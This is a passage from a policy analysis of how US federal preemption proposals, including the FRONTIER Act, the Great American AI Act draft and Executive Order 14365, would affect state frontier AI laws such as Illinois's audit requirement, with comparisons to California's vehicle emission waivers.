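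Some Republicans are also defending states' right to legislate. On June 16, 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on some state AI laws. The signers came from an unusually wide range of states, but they make up less than 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. They may also oppose a federal freeze without wanting a frontier law in their own state.

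The November 2026 elections may test whether party control affects the spread of frontier AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more states. If frontier laws spread as ACC II did, whose 11 adopters all had Democratic legislatures, those six states are now more likely to pass one. But many of the winning candidates had talked about data centres and digital surveillance, which are separate issues from catastrophic risk. Most states that Democrats already controlled had not passed a frontier law by November 2026, and Democratic-led Connecticut and Maine declined to adopt ACC II.

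All three states that have enacted frontier AI laws are under full Democratic control, but three are too few to show that party matters. If Democrats fully control about a third of the states, three picked at random would all be Democratic only about 4% of the time. That figure is only valid if the decisions were independent, and New York and Illinois borrowed from California. The three are also among the six most populous states, so size or the presence of technology companies might explain the result just as well. A different decision in the Utah Senate would have added a Republican state.

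The early history of the car standards is a good reason for caution. Two of the first three states to adopt them had Republican governors, so an observer in 1993 would have had no reason to expect the party divide that came later.

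## What federal preemption or an opt-in system would do to state AI laws

No federal statute overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Congress could pass one. How much the states would lose depends on its design, and there are four main possibilities:

- A temporary freeze stops states from passing or enforcing certain laws for a fixed number of years.
- Ceiling preemption overrides state rules that are stricter than the federal one.
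- Floor preemption overrides weaker state rules and leaves more protective ones standing.
- A licensed-state system bans state rules, but lets one state write its own with federal permission and lets others copy that state's text exactly. The Clean Air Act treats new cars this way.

### One audit rule under four designs

Of the three states, only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Suppose that in July 2027 Congress passes a law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't require audits.

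Under a three-year freeze, Illinois could not enforce its audit rule until July 2030, so it would lose two and a half years of audits. The statute would presumably remain law and become enforceable again afterwards, much as New Jersey's ACC II rule would if California's waiver were restored. Ceiling preemption would block Illinois's audits until Congress changed the law. Floor preemption would let Illinois keep them, and Michigan, where an audit bill is pending, could add its own.

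Under a licensed-state system, whether states can require audits depends on which state holds the license. If California holds it, Illinois loses its audit requirement, because California legislators removed audits from SB 53 in 2025 and a state that copies California's law can't add them back. If Illinois holds it, Illinois can keep the requirement for as long as the federal permission lasts, and California can adopt it by copying Illinois's text.

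If the federal law had a good audit rule, Illinois would lose little at first under any of these designs. But the designs would differ in what Illinois could do if the federal audits turned out to be weak.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill that the Senate could pass by simple majority. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Supporters cut the period to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". An attempt to attach preemption to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 also failed, according to Tech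 Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

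The order binds federal agencies but does not displace any state law. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute overrides it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, asking for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law either.

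The president therefore has less power over SB 53 than over California's car standards. EPA could withdraw California's waiver in 2019 because the car standards required one, but SB 53 needs no federal permission. Lawsuits can still pressure a state even without a judgment. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. Colorado may have had other reasons to rewrite that law, which dealt with automated decisions rather than frontier models.

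On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework that has no legal force.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In return, large frontier developers would have federal duties much like those in the three state laws, plus audits every six months by federally licensed private auditors. These would replace the yearly audits that Illinois requires.

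The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as "federalizing" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It also says the draft would displace outright a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

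Trahan's office compared the draft to the Clean Air Act because state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. The comparison only partly fits, because states that find the federal car emission limits too weak can adopt California's, but under the draft states could only enforce what Congress had written.

Lawyers disagree about how many state laws the draft would reach. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does rather than how legislators label it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses. A state chatbot law might be preempted for the same reason if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. The Court had taken much the same approach to the Clean Air Act in its 2004 ruling on vehicle fleets.

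Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he overlooks the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of numerical weights, which few companies produce, and leaves states free to regulate the products built on it. A chatbot company can meet Idaho's child-safety rules with filters, account settings and human review, without retraining a model. This argument is convincing for most existing laws, but less so for Bullock's larger worry, the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny. Some of those laws would probably regulate model development under any interpretation.

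### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause within weeks. On July 23, 2026, they introduced the draft's main safety rules as a separate House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would keep laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft, endorsed the narrower bill, according to Capitol Releases.

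Within those three areas, though, the bill restricts the states more than the draft did, because Section 9's limit on state laws has no end date, while the draft's freeze was temporary.

The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations that a state adopts after the federal law passes, Illinois keeps its audit requirement, but Michigan can't copy it. If it means obligations that go beyond the federal ones, Illinois keeps only the obligations that match federal ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the sponsors apparently meant to displace existing laws too, though a court might read the text differently.

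Federal requirements would replace Illinois's audits. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly compliance audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to let a licensed "independent verification organization" continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

The federal duties would apply to a somewhat different set of companies than state laws do, because the bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $20 million a year in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need a federal audit, although no state requires a framework or audit from it today. One with $600 million a year in revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would not need a federal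 audit, and Illinois might no longer be able to require one. The first kind of company is probably more common, since training a frontier model is expensive and sales come later.

The clause on incident reporting is broader than the federal duties that would replace state law. It covers safety incidents involving "an AI model" of any size, while the federal reporting duty applies only to models above 10^26 operations. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a small medical model to report safety failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that courts might apply the clause to AI laws protecting patients and consumers.

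On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. The bill would also add audit and disclosure duties for companies that use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was still to come at the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

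The executive order is the only one of these measures in effect.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Design | Effect on Illinois's yearly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Removed by the Senate | Freeze of ten years, later five | Would have stopped them, with no replacement |
| Executive Order 14365 | In effect, but not a statute | Lawsuits and funding conditions | None unless a court rules against Illinois |
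| White House framework | Request to Congress | One national standard | None |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split into several bills | Three-year freeze with federal duties | Would replace them with federal audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Bill in committee | Ceiling in three areas, no end date | Would probably replace them with yearly federal audits |
| FRONTIER Act as outlined in November | Summary only | Floor | Would leave them in place if they are more protective |

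### What the new Congress may change

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the House and Senate do not both pass H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends in early January, the bill lapses and someone must reintroduce it.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can block a freeze or a ceiling without any Republican votes, but they can't enact a floor on their own. Overcoming a Senate filibuster would take four Republican votes, and the bill would also need President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour.

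The Trump administration has spent a year attacking state AI laws, so Trump may not sign a bill that protects the strictest ones. But Bullock describes a remarkable shift among administration officials since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Some had considered requiring companies to get a federal license before releasing such models.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A federal floor would address one of the main complaints about that draft, but Democrats may also disagree about the federal duties. The state laws will probably operate without a federal statute for at least part of 2027.

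### A licensed state for AI

The FRONTIER Act has no waiver for any state. A licensed-state system for AI is hypothetical, but the vehicle emission rules show fairly well how one would work.

Congress would ban state rules for frontier developers, except in states that had adopted such a law before October 1, 2025. Only California would qualify, having adopted its law two days before the cut-off. New York would also have qualified if the cut-off were three months later. The Commerce Department would have to grant California a waiver unless it found the state's rules unreasonable or unnecessary, and other states could then copy California's text.

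Under an opt-in system, companies would no longer have to worry about 50 different laws, because they would face at most two sets of rules. New York and Illinois would have to replace their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15-day deadline.

States would gain much less from adopting California's AI law than they did from adopting its vehicle standards, because a safety framework published for California already applies everywhere. Each additional state that adopted the law would mostly add another attorney general who could sue.

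Copying states would also lose the protection that separate laws give one another. In the earlier illustration, each state's law had a 20% chance of disappearing and Congress had a 30% chance of overriding them all, which left a 31% chance that nothing survived of three separate laws. Under a licensed-state system, the copies disappear if California repeals its law. They also disappear if a later administration withdraws the waiver. If the chance of that is 25%, the chance that nothing survives is

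1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75) = 58%

These probabilities are invented, and a Congress that had agreed to such a system might be less likely to override it. But even if the risk of an override fell to zero, the result would be 1 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 40%, still worse than with three separate laws.

Requiring identical text would also keep other states from correcting mistakes. If Illinois found that auditors were too lenient with the companies that hired them, it could not tighten its rule until California did. If California raised its computing threshold, the other states would have to do the same or lose the power to enforce their copies.

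Putting one state in charge lets other states benefit from its expertise. CARB has studied vehicle emissions for decades, and smaller states without the staff to repeat its work could rely on it. California might build a comparable agency for AI, since many of the country's specialists live nearby.

But California depends on the leading AI companies for jobs and taxes, whereas the largest carmakers were based in Michigan and abroad. It may therefore be more willing to compromise with AI companies than it was with General Motors. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 is consistent with that concern, though he may have had other reasons for opposing the bill. If California had been the only state allowed to write its own AI rules, his veto would have kept every other state from adopting such a law.

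### What the 2025 revocation suggests

Congress can't use the Congressional Review Act against SB 53, as it did against California's vehicle emission waivers in 2025, because the Act applies only to federal agency rules and SB 53 is a state statute. To override SB 53, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, or fit the override into a budget bill, as supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to do.

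A waiver system would remove this protection. The federal government would decide whether California could regulate, so a later administration could withdraw the waiver or send it to Congress as a "rule", which a simple majority might be able to cancel. Congress could lower the risk by writing into the statute that a waiver is not a rule and that no agency may withdraw it. The Senate voted to cancel EPA's waivers in 2025 even though EPA had said they were not rules, but senators would find it harder to ignore a statute.

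Ceiling preemption has a similar weakness. The FRONTIER Act leaves important details to federal regulations, including how to license the verification organizations that would assess the largest developers. The CRA would presumably apply to these regulations because they would be agency rules. If a later Congress and president cancelled the licensing rule, the largest developers would still have to hire a licensed organization, but there might be none to hire, and the Commerce Department could not issue a substantially similar rule. Section 9(b) would still stop Illinois from filling the gap because it is part of the statute. The yearly compliance audit would also survive because the bill itself requires it.

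Congress could avoid this by making the ban on state rules apply only while the federal ones are in force. That condition would also keep state rules in place until the federal ones begin. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill's ban would take effect immediately, while the private market for verification would take years to develop. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California could lose its framework requirement that day, but developers would not need a federal framework until March 1, 2028. The gap for audits would be only about two months if the federal audits began on time, because Illinois's do not start until 2028.

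The car rules also show why states might want to keep a fallback. Under the 2009 deal with the Obama administration, the adopting states kept the power to enforce their own greenhouse gas limits, which mattered once EPA repealed the federal ones. With a permanent federal ceiling on state AI laws, states would have no such fallback if the federal AI rules were repealed.

Other states could get much of the uniformity without a ceiling by copying the clause in Illinois's law that accepts compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Companies would follow one federal rule for as long as the states thought it good enough, and the state duties would return if Congress repealed it. The drawback for companies is that each state would decide for itself what counts as equivalent.

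### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that differing state rules can put companies in an impossible position. His best example is online safety, where states require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He adds that the cost burdens small businesses most, and that some may leave a state rather than comply.

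CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the total depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers all state AI laws, not just frontier AI laws, and CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

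These arguments are much weaker for frontier laws. The three that exist are nearly identical, and small businesses don't train models with more than 10^26 operations. In a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act praised the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. A company that can afford to train such a model can presumably afford to file reports in several states. The case for uniformity would be stronger if states began to require different safety tests or model behaviour.

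A better argument for federal action, which Bullock makes, is that states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI well. Illinois's auditors will work for the companies they audit, so they will compete to be the least troublesome, and SB 315 doesn't explicitly empower any agency to write detailed rules that would prevent this. California can't require more than the statutory minimum either. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for frameworks and decide who may work as an auditor.

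Some decisions probably have to be federal in any case. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock objects that officials improvised with powers Congress had designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would set a procedure for emergency orders, with a hearing and a 45-day limit on the first order, for which no state could offer a substitute.

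But these arguments for a federal law don't explain why it should also stop states from going further. Bullock thinks the June draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows its preemption. He would accept strong federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced state laws on only those subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, but it has no end date, so it could lock in rules written for the models of 2026. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the department couldn't extend the law to smaller models if they became dangerous.

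Support for state authority doesn't always extend to catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill died after the White House opposed it, said at the panel Keith covered that states should keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still objected to the three-year freeze in the June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and plans to reintroduce his bill.

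A federal floor would let Congress build federal capacity without stopping the states, but it would give companies less certainty. Butler responds that if Congress matched the strongest state protections, states would have little reason to add more, and courts could handle direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules. That seems plausible for the next few years, since only three states have frontier laws.

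Deciding which state laws are "more protective" would be harder. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. But if a state required companies to publish more of their test results on biological weapons, outside experts could check the companies' work, but the results might also help terrorists. The Clean Air Act leaves this kind of judgment mainly to California. If Congress left it to judges, companies could challenge each stricter state law in court. If Congress gave it to the Commerce Department, states would again depend on a federal decision that the next administration could reverse.
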